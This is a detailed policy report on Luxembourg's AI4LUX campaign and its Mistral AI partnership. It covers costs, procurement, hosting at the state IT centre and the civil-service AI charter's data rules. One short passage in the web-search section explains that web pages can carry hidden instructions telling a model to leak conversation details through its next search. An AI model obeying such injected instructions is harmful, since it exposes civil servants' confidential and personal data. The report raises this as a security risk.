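# AI4LUX: Luxembourg's AI campaign and its partnership with Mistral AI

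## The campaign, the chatbot and the organisations involved

AI4LUX is the Luxembourg government's national campaign on artificial intelligence. Prime Minister Luc Frieden launched it on 4 March 2026 (Chronicle.lu, 2026) and presented the government's priorities at a joint press conference with Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral AI. The campaign's website lists the state's AI projects and explains what each is meant to do for the public.

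In its launch statement, *Kickoff of the national campaign on artificial intelligence "AI4LUX"* (2026), Frieden's government also announced that all civil servants would get a chatbot "in the coming weeks". A second chatbot would answer legal questions on Legilux, the official website for legislation, and others would help people and companies find information on the most visited government websites.

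Of the promised chatbots, only the one for staff had a timetable, which was loose. The statement gave no date for the Legilux chatbot and described the website chatbots as projects in preparation with local partners.

AI4LUX is a campaign, separate from the deal with Mistral that the government signed almost nine months before the campaign existed. The campaign's home page, the Government of Luxembourg's *AI in service of People*, blurs this distinction somewhat because its mascot, Lumi, introduces the ministries' AI projects and then presents the Mistral partnership as the way to carry them out. Some of those projects, including the legal one, were already in a national strategy published before the government signed the deal.

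### From the strategy to the launch

Luxembourg published its first strategic vision for AI in 2019. The government said the spread of new AI tools in 2023 made a revision necessary, and Frieden announced one in June 2024. On 19 May 2025 three ministers, Elisabeth Margue, Stéphanie Obertin and Lex Delles, presented the result, which Innovative Initiatives' *Digital Sovereignty 2030* describes as a three-part plan for data, AI and quantum technologies.

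The plan provided for about €3 billion up to 2030. Delles, the economy minister, told two parliamentary committees that the money would cover six years and come partly from private companies, according to the Chambre des Députés' *Procès-verbal de la réunion du 5 juin 2025* (2025). The total included about €200 million for two large computers and €216 million for digital work at the state's IT centre, but no separate amount for chatbots for staff.

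The strategy of the Government of Luxembourg (2025) set out seven objectives for public administration, including better service for citizens, more efficient internal processes, support for models that handle Luxembourgish, and a public register of the algorithms that administrations use. It also shows that the IT centre already had AI assistants in its service catalogue before the Mistral chatbot. The argument for them was that free assistants on the web put sensitive data at risk, whereas a contract between the supplier and the IT centre gave better protection.

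The French text of the Government of Luxembourg's strategy, *La stratégie du Luxembourg en matière d'intelligence artificielle*, recommends adaptable agreements over long commitments to currently available AI. It also encourages public bodies to prefer open-source models, which anyone may use, study, modify and share, where possible. A month later the government entered a multiannual partnership with a single company. The partnership is compatible with this advice if the contract leaves the state free to switch, but the strategy could not settle the contract's terms.

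Members of parliament debated the plan on 5 June 2025 at the request of Joëlle Welfring's party. Welfring asked about the effects on jobs and public finances and about the timetable. Margue replied that the consultation had been broad and had included a high committee on which trade unions sit. According to the minutes, nobody mentioned Mistral.

Frieden and four other ministers signed the partnership twelve days later, on 17 June. *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (Government of Luxembourg, 2025) sets out aims that go well beyond a chatbot. Mistral would open an office in Luxembourg and create skilled jobs. The state would adopt the company's AI in its services, and public research institutes would work with Mistral, particularly on AI whose reasoning people can inspect when checking compliance with rules. The defence minister signed a separate contract for the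 armed forces. All the solutions would run on site, so that sensitive data stayed under the state's exclusive control. This went further than the strategy, which had relied on the contract with the supplier in its case for the existing assistants.

At a technology event that month, Frieden said that AI "has to go together with a sovereign data economy", according to Startup Luxembourg's *Luxembourg signs strategic partnership with Mistral AI* (2025). The announcement gave no price, but All Eyes On Me's *AI4LUX* (2026) later put it at €40 million over five years.

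In December 2025 the cabinet adopted another plan, the Digital Government Strategy 2026-2030, which aims to make public services fully digital. AI4LUX launched on 4 March 2026. On 12 March the government held a round table on AI with representatives of employees, the civil service and businesses.

### The people and organisations

Luc Frieden has been more personally involved in the project than is usual for a prime minister. He signed the partnership, led the launch and supplied the campaign's recurring phrase, AI of a European kind "with a Luxembourg touch". Stéphanie Obertin is minister for digitalisation and for research and higher education, so she is responsible for both the staff chatbot and the research side of the partnership.

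Mistral AI, founded in Paris in 2023, develops language models and sells software built on them. Arthur Mensch is its co-founder and chief executive, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). Mistral AI's *Government of Luxembourg integrates AI solutions across government operations* (2026) describes the partnership much as the government does. Luxembourg later invested €10 million in the company's funding round in September 2026, according to Tageblatt's *Luxemburg investiert 10 Millionen Euro in Mistral AI* (2026).

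The Centre des technologies de l'information de l'État (CTIE) runs the chatbot on the state's side. Parliament created a state IT centre by a law of 29 March 1974, according to a Chronicle.lu article marking the centre's fiftieth anniversary, and the CTIE now provides IT services to the government, ministries and administrations. It had 641 staff at the end of 2025, up from 445 four years earlier, according to *question parlementaire n° 4163* (Wilmes and Frieden, 2026), a written answer to a member of parliament. But 50 newly created posts there were vacant in June 2026.

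The phrase "all civil servants" can be read in several ways. According to the same answer, the state employed 38,918 people at the end of 2025, of whom 23,848 had the legal status of civil servant. By sector, 19,170 people worked in education and 13,122 in general administration, where letters, files and notes make up much of the work. The promise could therefore cover about 13,000, 24,000 or 39,000 people, and any later figure for the share of staff using the chatbot could vary threefold depending on which total is used.

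Language makes the assistant's task harder in Luxembourg than it would be in Paris. Under a 1984 law, legislation is in French, but administrations may work in French, German or Luxembourgish. The law, as quoted in the Government of Luxembourg's *About... Languages in Luxembourg*, requires an office to reply "as far as possible" in whichever of the three a person writes in. A useful assistant therefore has to switch between all three, often within one file. It will probably be weakest in Luxembourgish, because far less text exists in that language to train a model on, a shortage the 2025 strategy acknowledges.

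### One request, step by step

Suppose a civil servant has a ten-page file containing letters in German and a ministry's notes in French, and wants a half-page summary before a meeting. She attaches the file in Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, and asks for the summary. A chatbot is a program that lets users type messages to a language model and read its replies. Here, the software extracts the text from the file and sends it to the model with her request.

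The language model writes the summary. It is a program trained on large amounts of text, mostly by predicting the next fragment of a passage and adjusting billions of internal numbers when the prediction is poor. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. Given the file and the request, it calculates which fragment should come next, adds it, and repeats this until the summary is complete. A current model can easily process ten pages at once.

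This basic procedure does not check the finished summary against the file. The summary will often be good, but if the model leaves out a deadline or assigns a sum of money to the wrong applicant, the text will still read smoothly, and she will catch the mistake only by checking the file herself.

Now suppose she asks whether the application in the file meets the current rules. The ten pages do not contain the rules, and what the model learned about Luxembourg law in training may be limited or out of date. With retrieval, a search program finds passages that seem relevant in a set of documents, such as the laws in force, and adds them to her request so that the model can base its answer on them. However, the search can miss the passage that matters. The 2025 strategy already described such tools, including one that helps tax officials find information in investment funds' documents.

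If forty similar files arrive every week, she may want to automate the work with an agent, a language model set up to carry out a task in several steps. It would open each file, work out what it concerns, write the summary and send it to the right unit. The government promised in March that civil servants could build their own agents. But an agent that misreads a file at the first step will carry on through the remaining steps, and a person may not see the result until someone complains.

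On-site hosting means that the computing takes place on the customer's own machines. With an ordinary web chatbot, the user's document travels to computers that the supplier or a cloud company controls. But a trained model is a very large file of numbers, which a supplier can give to a customer to run. Mistral also lets the public download some of its models; Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) covered one such release in October 2026. In Luxembourg's arrangement, the ten pages go from the civil servant's desk to the CTIE, which sends back the summary.

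That changes who can access the text, but the summary would be just as accurate if the same model ran elsewhere. The government calls the chatbot "sovereign", which roughly means that the state can run and control it itself. People disagree about how much of the technology a state must control for the term to apply.

### What the government wants from the tools

The campaign's page on Le Chat, the Government of Luxembourg's *Everyday administrative tasks, powered by AI*, describes two groups of uses. The first supports work that a person is already doing, through research for files and notes and translation for international exchanges. The second is delegating tasks such as checking lists, sorting mail and classifying documents. The state plans to build AI directly into the specialised programs that administrations use in a later phase of the project.

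The difference between the two groups matters more than the page suggests. Someone who asks for a translation will normally read it before sending it. Software that sorts mail is meant to save people from going through it themselves, so the second group needs a lower error rate, or regular spot checks, to be useful.

Obertin described the purpose in similar terms at a government conference in June 2026, adding that the aim was to make civil servants' work easier, not to replace them. RTL Lëtzebuerg's *eGovDay* (2026) quotes her describing tasks as "redundant", by which she seems to mean repetitive.

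The most developed plan for the public is a legal one called 4LM. The May 2025 strategy mentioned training a language model specialised in Luxembourg's legal texts. According to the campaign's project page, the Government of Luxembourg's *4LM*, the first step is a chatbot on Legilux that will give people and companies initial guidance on which law applies and what it means in simple terms. Translation of legal texts and a tool to help civil servants assess and draft bills should follow. The page warns that the chatbot will not replace professional legal advice.

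### What evidence there is

The government claims that Le Chat saves time, reduces workload and lowers the risk of errors, but its page includes no measurements of these effects. The claim about errors is the boldest, because a model can catch a tired person's mistakes but also make its own. Only a comparison of finished work would show which effect is larger.

Different parts of the story need different evidence. Contracts and parliamentary answers establish what the state bought. Technical documents and staff rules show how the system should work and what people may put into it, and deployment figures show whether anyone uses it. Surveys and staff testimony reveal what users like, distrust or ignore, but they are a weak guide to time saved, because few people know how long a task would have taken without the system. Measuring time saved requires timed tests, preferably with a comparison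 group. Assessing sovereignty requires facts about who owns the company and who supplies its equipment.

France's evaluation of its own chatbot, Assistant IA, is an example of what a government can publish. France tested the chatbot on 10,000 licences from December 2025 to June 2026. The Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique (2026), the French state's reform office, evaluated it using four questionnaires in the economic and finance ministries, 20 interviews, and focus groups with 33 participants. The opening questionnaire drew 1,359 responses, and the one on users' experience in March drew 874. Such a drop can make results look too favourable if people who have lost interest stop answering. The office partly guarded against this by also surveying staff who had never tried the assistant, 221 of whom replied. All of this evidence is self-reported, and the office did not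 time staff at work.

The Luxembourg Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, has called for systematic evaluation of the policies under the national AI strategy. Neither the launch statement nor the campaign's page on the chatbot includes or mentions an assessment of Le Chat, though one may exist within the administration or in a less prominent publication.

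## What the government bought, and whether it was Mistral's first state client

The Mistral partnership reportedly costs €40 million over five years, but this has been only partly confirmed. In June 2025, the Government of Luxembourg did not say how long the partnership would last, and its launch statement in March 2026 gave neither a price nor a number of licences.

The figures come from All Eyes On Me, a jobs and recruitment website, which also reported that 700 civil servants already had access at the launch and that the number of licences could gradually increase to 50,000. Tageblatt, a national daily newspaper, gave the same price in September 2026 and added that the money was mainly for licences and support. It did not mention the five years or the numbers of users.

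A five-year contract is plausible. In a copy of a job advert, *Account Manager*, Mistral AI seeks someone to look after the Luxembourg government and develop a "5-year strategic roadmap", though that planning period need not match the length of a contract. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also told French deputies in May 2026 that many private companies choose to work with Mistral for five or seven years, according to the record of the Assemblée nationale. If the €40 million covered only three years, the annual cost would be about €13 million instead of €8 million.

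The user numbers are less certain because both come only from All Eyes On Me. A figure of 700 would make sense for a trial before general release. But 50,000 is more than the state's entire workforce of 38,918, including teachers, so it is probably an upper limit that leaves room for growth or for public bodies outside the central state. The website wrote only that the number "could" rise that far, which is not evidence that the government bought 50,000 licences.

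### What the money covers

Mensch described two ways Mistral charges customers. Some customers use models on Mistral's machines and pay by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. Others have Mistral install its software on their own machines. They pay for the processors and storage themselves, and pay Mistral a licence fee plus a fee for services.

Luxembourg's on-site arrangement matches the second model, and so does Tageblatt's description of the money as mainly for licences and support. The €40 million therefore probably doesn't cover the servers, electricity or CTIE staff. The contract might include some equipment, but the full cost of the chatbot is almost certainly higher than what Mistral receives.

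"Support" could mean a help desk or Mistral's engineers building applications alongside civil servants. The second is much more expensive and closer to what Mensch described as the services part of the business. The partnership also includes research with public institutes and projects such as the legal chatbot, but the government has not said who pays for the research or whether the €40 million also covers the chatbot. The €10 million that the state invested in Mistral's shares in September 2026 is separate.

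Mistral AI describes the defence minister's contract as a "specific contract" to bring AI tools into the activities of the Luxembourg Armed Forces. Neither side gave a value, a list of tasks or a number of users. It is also unclear whether the headline figure of €40 million includes this contract, so the figure either overstates the amount meant for civil servants or understates the state's total spending on Mistral.

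Luxembourg's public description of its contract is only about a sentence long, but a French agreement gives some idea of what a military contract of this kind can cover. France's armed forces ministry awarded Mistral a framework agreement on 16 December 2025, according to *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*, a page by the investment research firm Sacra. It gives the armed forces, the ministry's departments and affiliated public bodies access to Mistral's tools. Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* lists uses from aeronautics research to processing naval mapping data, and says the aim is to speed up decisions without automating combat decisions.

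### The cost per user

The €40 million comes to €8 million a year over five years. The cost per person depends almost entirely on who is counted. The three middle rows below use the state's end-of-2025 staff figures.

| Group | People | Cost per person per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Users reported at the launch | 700 | about €11,400 |
| Staff in general administration | 13,122 | about €610 |
| Staff with the legal status of civil servant | 23,848 | about €335 |
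| All state employees | 38,918 | about €206 |
| Maximum number of licences reported | 50,000 | €160 |

None of these figures is the price of a licence. The money also pays for support, in an unknown proportion, and the state's own machines are probably an extra cost. The first and last rows are also calculated as if the number of users stayed fixed for five years. The €11,400 figure is a full year's fee divided among the few people who had access before the general release. The €160 figure is based on 50,000 people having access from the first day.

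A fairer method is to divide the total by the number of user-years it buys, where one user-year is one person's access for one year. If the number of users grew steadily from 700 to all 38,918 state employees over the five years, the average would be about 19,800 users, and the cost about €404 per user per year. If growth took only one year and the number then stayed level, the cost would fall to about €228. A plausible figure is therefore between €200 and €400 if the government eventually reaches everyone, and higher if it stops at office staff. These figures are illustrations, since the government has not published a schedule of licences.

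Producing text is likely to account for little of this cost, judging by a token price Mensch gave as an example. He said Mistral charges €1 per million tokens that a customer sends to one of its models and €3 per million that the model generates. A ten-page file is very roughly 7,000 tokens and a half-page summary about 400, so the summary would cost less than one cent. A fee of €160 would pay for more than 15,000 of them, and few civil servants will ask for that many in a year. The state is paying mainly for software it can run itself and for people who help it do so.

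That could change if staff move from summaries to agents, which generate a lot of intermediate text while working through a task. Mensch put the computing cost of heavy use at about €10,000 per employee per year. For 38,918 people, that would be €389 million a year, almost fifty times the reported annual payment to Mistral. He was extrapolating from his own company, where engineers hand most of their programming to agents, and he sells computing capacity, so this is a very high estimate for a school or a tax office. But Luxembourg runs the chatbot on its own machines, so if use grew, the state would have to pay for more hardware, which the €40 million probably does not include.

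### The budget question in parliament

On 22 January 2026, a few weeks before the campaign began, Sven Clement, a member of parliament, submitted question number 3516 about the Global AI Index 2025. The index, published by The Observer, ranked Luxembourg 27th of 93 countries overall but only 57th for government strategy. Its compilers had just given more weight to concrete investment and spending plans. Clement asked whether Luxembourg lacked such plans for research, infrastructure and training, or whether the government had failed to pass the data on.

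The question went jointly to the ministers for the economy and for digitalisation. Digitalisation minister Obertin (2026) replied on 10 February that the question did not fall within her remit and gave no reason. She had co-signed the Mistral partnership.

Economy minister Delles answered on 17 February in *Réponse du ministre de l’Économie, des PME, de l'Énergie et du Tourisme*. He said the low rank probably reflected a delay, because such indexes generally rely on documents from earlier years and Luxembourg had published its new strategy in 2025. He added that small countries do badly on indicators based on absolute volumes. On funding, he pointed to the €3 billion plan for data, AI and quantum technologies.

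This did not answer Clement's question, because the plan includes private money and covers two fields besides AI. According to the Chambre des Députés, the total also combines the cost of new infrastructure with the running costs of the services attached to it. The state's AI budget for any given year cannot be worked out from that total.

The delay is a reasonable explanation for part of the low rank. But Delles said the category rewards published, quantified commitments, and he did not mention the contract the government had signed with Mistral eight months earlier. At €40 million, that contract would be about 1.3% of the €3 billion, if the government counts it there.

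### How the state chose Mistral

The government has not explained in its announcements how it chose Mistral. EU law normally requires a state to open a contract of this size to competition, but it allows direct awards in some cases, such as when only one supplier can do the work for technical reasons. Some defence contracts also follow special rules. Luxembourg may have held a competition or relied on one of these exceptions. A published award notice would show which it did and would normally include the contract's value.

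The digitalisation ministry's LLM4Gov call for bids was for a study comparing language models, though it can be mistaken for the missing competition. GovTech Lab, a state programme that invites outside firms to solve digital problems for the administration, ran the call for the ministry. Bids had to be below €79,000 before VAT and were due by 19 November 2024.

The study was to examine leading proprietary and open-source models for up to eight uses. The candidate uses, which included summarising, analysing documents and finding information, had come from more than 400 replies to a survey of ministries and administrations. The winning firm would estimate what each model would cost to set up and run over five years, and compare public cloud services with on-site hosting. The models had to handle at least French, German, English and Luxembourgish, but the ministry set no minimum accuracy for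 any of them.

GovTech Lab told bidders that the study was neutral between suppliers. It also ruled out any firm that would have to evaluate its own product, so Mistral could hardly have carried out the study if its models were among those compared. The winning firm could still compete for later deployment work, which suggests that the ministry expected to select suppliers for deployment separately.

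The timing makes it hard to tell whether the study influenced the choice of Mistral. GovTech Lab planned to start in early 2025 and expected the work to take about six months, with a final deadline of December 2025. Five ministers signed with Mistral on 17 June 2025. The study would have been nearly complete by then if it began in January and kept to schedule, but it could have ended months after the decision if it was delayed.

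The results would be useful even now, because the study was supposed to address several questions the purchase raises. One was whether the administration needed a single versatile model or several specialised ones, and GovTech Lab told bidders that both were possible. The evidence may be thin, however, because bidders could compare models using public information without testing them. The ministry also did not yet know how many people would use the system, which makes any estimate of the five-year cost uncertain.

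Frieden (2026) later gave a political reason for working with Mistral. In *An AI of Europe, by Europe, for Europe*, a speech in Brussels on 7 May 2026, he argued that governments should use their own purchases to create demand for European technology. He presented the Mistral contract as proof that Europe could build and deploy AI at scale. He also argued for speed, saying that "AI does not reward perfectionists, it rewards the fast."

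Choosing a supplier to meet those aims is very different from comparing suppliers neutrally. If the supplier had to be European, there were few candidates, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Mistral may have been the best choice on those terms, but the government has published nothing that shows whether Mistral would have won a contest on accuracy, price and quality in Luxembourgish.

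### The claim to be first

Luxembourg's supporters have claimed in several ways that it came first. Frieden made the most precise claim in the same speech, when he referred to "the first whole-of-government contract ever with Mistral AI". All Eyes On Me called Luxembourg the first country to reach a global cooperation agreement "of this scale" with the company. Tageblatt put "worldwide unique" in quotation marks when describing the partnership. Mistral does not call it a first of any kind on its own page about Luxembourg.

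The claim that Luxembourg was Mistral's "first state client" is broader than any of these, and the evidence does not support it. A state can become a client through one ministry or agency, and Mistral has worked with several. Mensch told the French deputies that Mistral's customers in France included the state's digital directorate, the employment agency France Travail and the Caisse des dépôts, a public financial institution. He did not say when each had signed.

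Armenia is another candidate. Mistral AI's *Ministry of High-Tech Industry of Armenia revolutionizes public services* (2026) describes a partnership with that ministry covering assistants for civil servants and better services for citizens. If the partnership began before June 2025, Luxembourg was not Mistral's first state client even outside France. The page is dated 24 April 2026, but so are Mistral's pages on Luxembourg and the French civil service. That is probably when the company put them online, so the date doesn't show which agreement came first.

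Armenia's agreement looks narrower than Luxembourg's. It is with a single ministry, whereas Luxembourg's government signed as a whole. Mistral describes the Armenian agreement's benefits as still to come and gives no number of users.

France had larger plans for its civil service. Laurent Marcangeli, then a minister, announced a partnership to "equip 10,000 civil servants" and eventually reach all 5.7 million public servants, according to Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026). France's trial of Assistant IA also had 10,000 licences, so the partnership and the trial are probably the same project.

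France was well ahead in number of users when AI4LUX began, with 10,000 licences against Luxembourg's reported 700 users. But Luxembourg's users made up a larger share of its workforce, about 1.8% of state employees, while 10,000 licences would cover less than 0.2% of France's 5.7 million public servants. The real gap is smaller, because the French total covers more of the public sector than the Luxembourg one. More important for Frieden's claim, France was running a trial with an end date, while Luxembourg had already committed to equipping everyone.

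The best evidence for Frieden's claim comes from Mensch, who was under oath. He told the deputies that Mistral had significant framework agreements with Luxembourg and was deploying its products in the country's central administration. He said it was not doing this on anything like that scale in France, although it did a lot of work with the armed forces ministry and, through the Caisse des dépôts, in the regions. Paperjam, a Luxembourg business magazine, took him to mean that Luxembourg was ahead of France in some areas of deployment.

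Mensch's statement has limits as evidence. He was urging French politicians to buy more AI from European companies, so he had a reason to present a small neighbour as the example to follow. He compared Luxembourg only with France and gave no numbers. France also remained the more valuable public customer. Mensch roughly estimated that public contracts brought in 20% of Mistral's software revenue, about half of it from French contracts. Luxembourg's €8 million a year would be less than 1% of the €1 billion in revenue that Mistral hoped to reach by the end of 2026.

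Mensch's wording also matters for the price. A framework agreement usually sets the terms for later orders, and the customer may not have to order the full amount. If Luxembourg's agreements work like this, the €40 million could be a ceiling or an estimate, and the 50,000 licences an option that the state may never use. Tageblatt's account of what the partnership "already" costs the state suggests a firm commitment, but only the contract would confirm whether there is one.

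Frieden's version is therefore probably right, because Luxembourg seems to have been the first country to sign an agreement with Mistral for its whole central government. No known agreement with France or Armenia had that scope when he spoke. The singular "contract" is slightly inaccurate, because the armed forces have their own. "Of this scale" is accurate only if scale means the share of the government that the agreement covers, because France had more licences in use in March 2026.

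Luxembourg may not keep even that distinction for long. In June 2026 the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, pledged €655 million for AI, including a single chatbot for about a million state employees, as Stanciuc reported in *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* (2026). The sum covers more than the chatbot, so it is of little use in judging whether Luxembourg paid a good price. The chatbot would serve about 25 times as many people as Luxembourg's state employs.

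## How the chatbot is hosted and what staff may do with it

Le Chat runs on machines at the CTIE, and staff may enter any type of data into it as long as web search is off. This rule comes from the AI charter, the Luxembourg Ministry for Digitalisation's *Lignes directrices pour l'utilisation responsable de l'intelligence artificielle dans l'Administration centrale*. The government has published much less about the model and equipment the chatbot uses.

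### A request without web search

When a civil servant attaches a confidential file in Le Chat and asks for a summary, the file goes over the state's network to a CTIE data centre. The model generates the summary there on a server with specialised processors.

According to the Government of Luxembourg, the CTIE hosts Le Chat and conversations stay within the state's secure IT infrastructure. Patrick Houtsch, the CTIE's director, told RTL Lëtzebuerg in June 2026 that the state runs the AI in its own data centres and that the data does not leave the state. The government has documented only where the chatbot runs, so the individual steps are an inference from how such software usually works.

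These statements all come from the people responsible for the system. They are plausible, since Mistral regularly installs its software on customers' machines, but an outside security audit would be better evidence. The charter sets no retention period, and it is unclear how long the CTIE keeps conversations or which of its employees can read them.

Neither the charter nor the campaign's page on Le Chat names the model version. By contrast, an agreement published by the French Ministry of the Economy (2025) commits the French state's digital directorate to providing an assistant that uses the commercial model Mistral Medium V3 "or higher".

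The version matters because models differ a lot in accuracy, including in Luxembourgish. A model on the CTIE's machines stays the same until someone installs a new one, so staff could be using an old model without knowing it. If the state publishes an evaluation of Le Chat, readers will need to know the version to judge whether the results still apply.

The charter and the campaign's page don't describe the hardware either. The number and type of processors limit how large a model the CTIE can run and how many people can use it at once. The chips almost certainly come from outside Europe. *Getting control where we can* (Gerut, 2026) quotes Mistral's technology chief, Timothée Lacroix, as saying there is "no equivalent in Europe".

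### The same request with web search

When web search is on, part of the work is done outside the CTIE. The ministry says this version of Le Chat is hosted at the CTIE but uses a function on the public cloud, meaning computers that a company rents out to many customers. The ministry does not name the company or explain what the software sends there.

If the civil servant asks whether the application in her file meets a rule that changed last month, the model, which still runs at the CTIE, probably turns her question into search terms. The software sends these to an outside search service, which returns passages from web pages. The model then uses the passages to write its answer.

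If this is how it works, the file stays at the CTIE, but to find a precise answer, the model could still include the applicant's name in its search terms, or a combination of facts that identifies a company. Because users do not write the search terms and may never see them, it makes sense that the charter keeps personal data out of the whole conversation instead of relying on staff to word their questions carefully.

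Web pages can also contain hidden instructions to a model, for example to put details from the conversation into its next search. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but the training does not always work.

Choosing a European cloud company would reduce some of these risks but not remove them. Mistral's own cloud is separate from the CTIE's installation. Customers of that cloud can choose the region where Mistral processes their data, but Mistral reserves the right to make limited transfers to subcontractors outside that region.

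### Which data may go into which service

RTL Lëtzebuerg mentioned an AI charter in June 2026. On 7 December the digitalisation minister, Stéphanie Obertin, discussed it with a committee representing government, civil society, employers, unions and researchers, according to Le Quotidien's *L'État se dote d'une charte IA* (2026).

The most practical part of the charter is a table of six services. The charter gives only their names, so the descriptions in the second column below are this report's own.

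| Service | What it is | Where it runs | What staff may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Chat, web search off | General chatbot | CTIE | Any type of data |
| Le Chat, web search on | The same chatbot with access to web pages | CTIE, with a function on the public cloud | No personal or sensitive data |
| Mistral Code | Programming assistant | CTIE | Any type of data |
| AI agents for SharePoint | Agents for documents on the state's shared workspaces and intranet | CTIE | Any type of data |
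| Agent as a service | Probably agents that the CTIE runs for administrations | CTIE | Any type of data |
| Copilot | Microsoft's AI assistant | Public cloud | No personal or sensitive data |

In the table, what staff may enter depends on where the service runs. This rule is easy to remember and doesn't require staff to understand how the models work. But the two versions of Le Chat differ by a single setting, so someone who switches on web search for a harmless question and forgets to switch it off could send out part of a confidential file with the next question. A technical block would be safer than a written rule, but the charter does not mention one.

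Permission to use "any type of data" also has limits. The Luxembourg Ministry for Digitalisation reminds staff that the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and the rules on professional secrecy still apply, and urges care with personal or confidential data in any AI tool. Staff can therefore use the table to check which services are secure enough for a document, but not whether they have a legal reason to process the personal data in it.

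According to the table, the cloud services may not receive personal or sensitive data, but in the surrounding text the ministry adds "confidential" data, which covers many documents that contain nothing about individuals. The safer reading is that confidential documents should stay out of the cloud services too.

### A public report, a tax file and a draft law

Staff can put a report that a ministry has already published into nearly any of the services, and web search can help by finding newer figures or reactions to it. If the report names people, however, a strict reading of the table would keep it out of Copilot and out of Le Chat with web search, because under the GDPR information about an identifiable person remains personal data after publication. Few civil servants are likely to expect that, and the charter does not discuss it.

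A tax file, for example, contains personal data and falls under professional secrecy, so staff may enter it only into services that run entirely at the CTIE. With web search off, a tax official could ask Le Chat to summarise the correspondence in a file. To look up a recent change in the tax rules, the official should start a new conversation, turn on web search and ask a general question without details from the file. A company's tax file may contain little personal data, but it is still confidential and needs the same treatment.

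A draft law usually contains no personal data, but before publication it may reveal a planned tax or a compromise between ministries. The text around the table clearly covers this, but the table itself does so only if "sensitive" includes political and commercial secrets. The drafter should therefore keep web search off while working on the draft. Even a general search can reveal that a ministry is suddenly studying how other countries tax a particular product. Once the government publishes the bill, the restriction is no longer needed.

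Mistakes seem most likely with Copilot, because Microsoft builds versions of it into programs such as Word and Outlook, where civil servants may already have a confidential document open. If Luxembourg's administrations use one of these versions, civil servants would have to move the work to another program to follow the charter.

### What the charter requires and what it recommends

The French text states some rules more firmly than others. The Luxembourg Ministry for Digitalisation uses "must not" (*ne doivent pas*) for only one rule on data: staff must not use freely available AI tools to process sensitive, personal or confidential data in an insecure way. Limiting the ban to insecure use weakens it, because the ministry does not explain how staff could use such a tool securely.

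Most of the other data rules use "should". Staff should not (*ne devraient pas*) share unpublished work information through apps the administration has not supplied. They should use only the CTIE's services for personal or confidential content. Installing or using other tools on work devices, or on private devices used for work, is "to be avoided" (*à éviter*). For work, staff should instead choose a service from LogOn, the CTIE's catalogue.

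The data protection authority, the CNPD, had already warned the public about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service, on 3 February 2025, noting that it was not designed for European consumers. Delles, Obertin and Margue (2025) described the warning to a member of parliament in *Réponse commune à la question parlementaire urgente n°1914*, four days, or possibly fewer, after he asked about the service.

The ministry holds each user "fully responsible" (*pleinement responsable*) for what they produce, even with help from AI. Staff who use Le Chat must still check the result, especially its accuracy. The ministry also tells them to use AI to complement their own thinking, and only where it is relevant, given its energy use.

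The labelling rules are the least strict. The use of AI in notes, documents and online publications "would merit" (*mériterait*) an explicit mention, particularly if a high-risk system contributed to a decision. Entirely AI-generated content for the general public would always merit a clear label. For internal documents, the ministry recommends a label when AI wrote substantial parts or when one would help transparency. The labels are meant to complement the public algorithm register, which was online by December 2026.

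On the charter's last page, the ministry states that staff of the central administration are obliged (*tenus*) to respect the instructions and apply them in their daily work. Because the charter is also a recommendation, this probably means that staff should follow it unless they have a good reason not to. The charter lists no penalties, though the GDPR and professional secrecy bind staff anyway.

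RTL Lëtzebuerg reported that the charter also forbids AI alone from taking decisions that directly affect citizens and requires a member of staff to check them. The published text does not state this rule explicitly, but it comes close by listing human intervention and oversight as the first of seven principles and making users responsible for their output. RTL may have paraphrased these passages or used another version.

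The rule also has a legal basis outside the charter, in Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Article 22 allows exceptions, for example when a national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. The sentence RTL reported is stricter because it has no exceptions.

### What on-site hosting protects against

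On-site hosting mainly protects data from outsiders. Neither Mistral nor a cloud company needs to receive the civil servant's file, so neither can lose it in a breach of its own systems, train a model on it or hand it to a foreign authority. Mistral's engineers could still see data if the CTIE gave them access to repair the system, and the government has not explained what access they have.

The arrangement also places the data with the CTIE, which already manages the national register of natural persons and the issuing of identity cards (Luxtoday, *The digitalisation of Luxembourg's public sector is gathering pace*, 2026). If the state trusts the centre with some of its most sensitive records, it can reasonably trust it with summaries of letters.

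It does little to prevent misuse by insiders, and could even make it worse. If the CTIE stores conversations, it has a record of what thousands of officials are working on, which would be valuable to a dishonest administrator or an intruder. Agents for SharePoint carry a related risk. Many organisations have documents that too many employees can open but nobody finds. An agent with retrieval could find them in seconds, so the administrations need to correct their access rights before they connect one.

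On-site hosting also cannot protect what staff paste into other tools. In the French government's April 2026 survey, *Perception des agents publics sur l'arrivée de l'IA au travail*, 55% of responding public employees said they used AI tools outside the official framework. The respondents were probably keener on AI than their colleagues, since 89% already used it at work, and Luxembourg may be different. But the result suggests that a ban works poorly unless the official tool is good enough to compete, so giving everyone Le Chat may do more than the charter to keep data out of other tools.

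On-site hosting does not prevent the chatbot from giving wrong answers. Staff may even take "secure" and "sovereign" to mean reliable, and check its answers less. The Luxembourg Ministry for Digitalisation does warn them that AI can produce text that seems well developed and credible but is inaccurate.

### Whether human checking works

Under the charter, the main protection against wrong answers is that a person checks them. This protection could be much weaker than it looks, because people tend to accept a machine's answers without checking them (automation bias).

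*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers gave some of the consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4, then a leading model, would tend to get it wrong. Those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. Consultants who also received a short introduction to writing good requests did worse than those who had GPT-4 alone.

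The consultants were well educated and had a reason to do well, so skill and motivation do not guarantee good checking. But the researchers chose the problem because the model would fail on it, and current models are far more accurate. The result shows what can happen when a model is wrong, but it cannot be used to estimate how often Le Chat makes mistakes.

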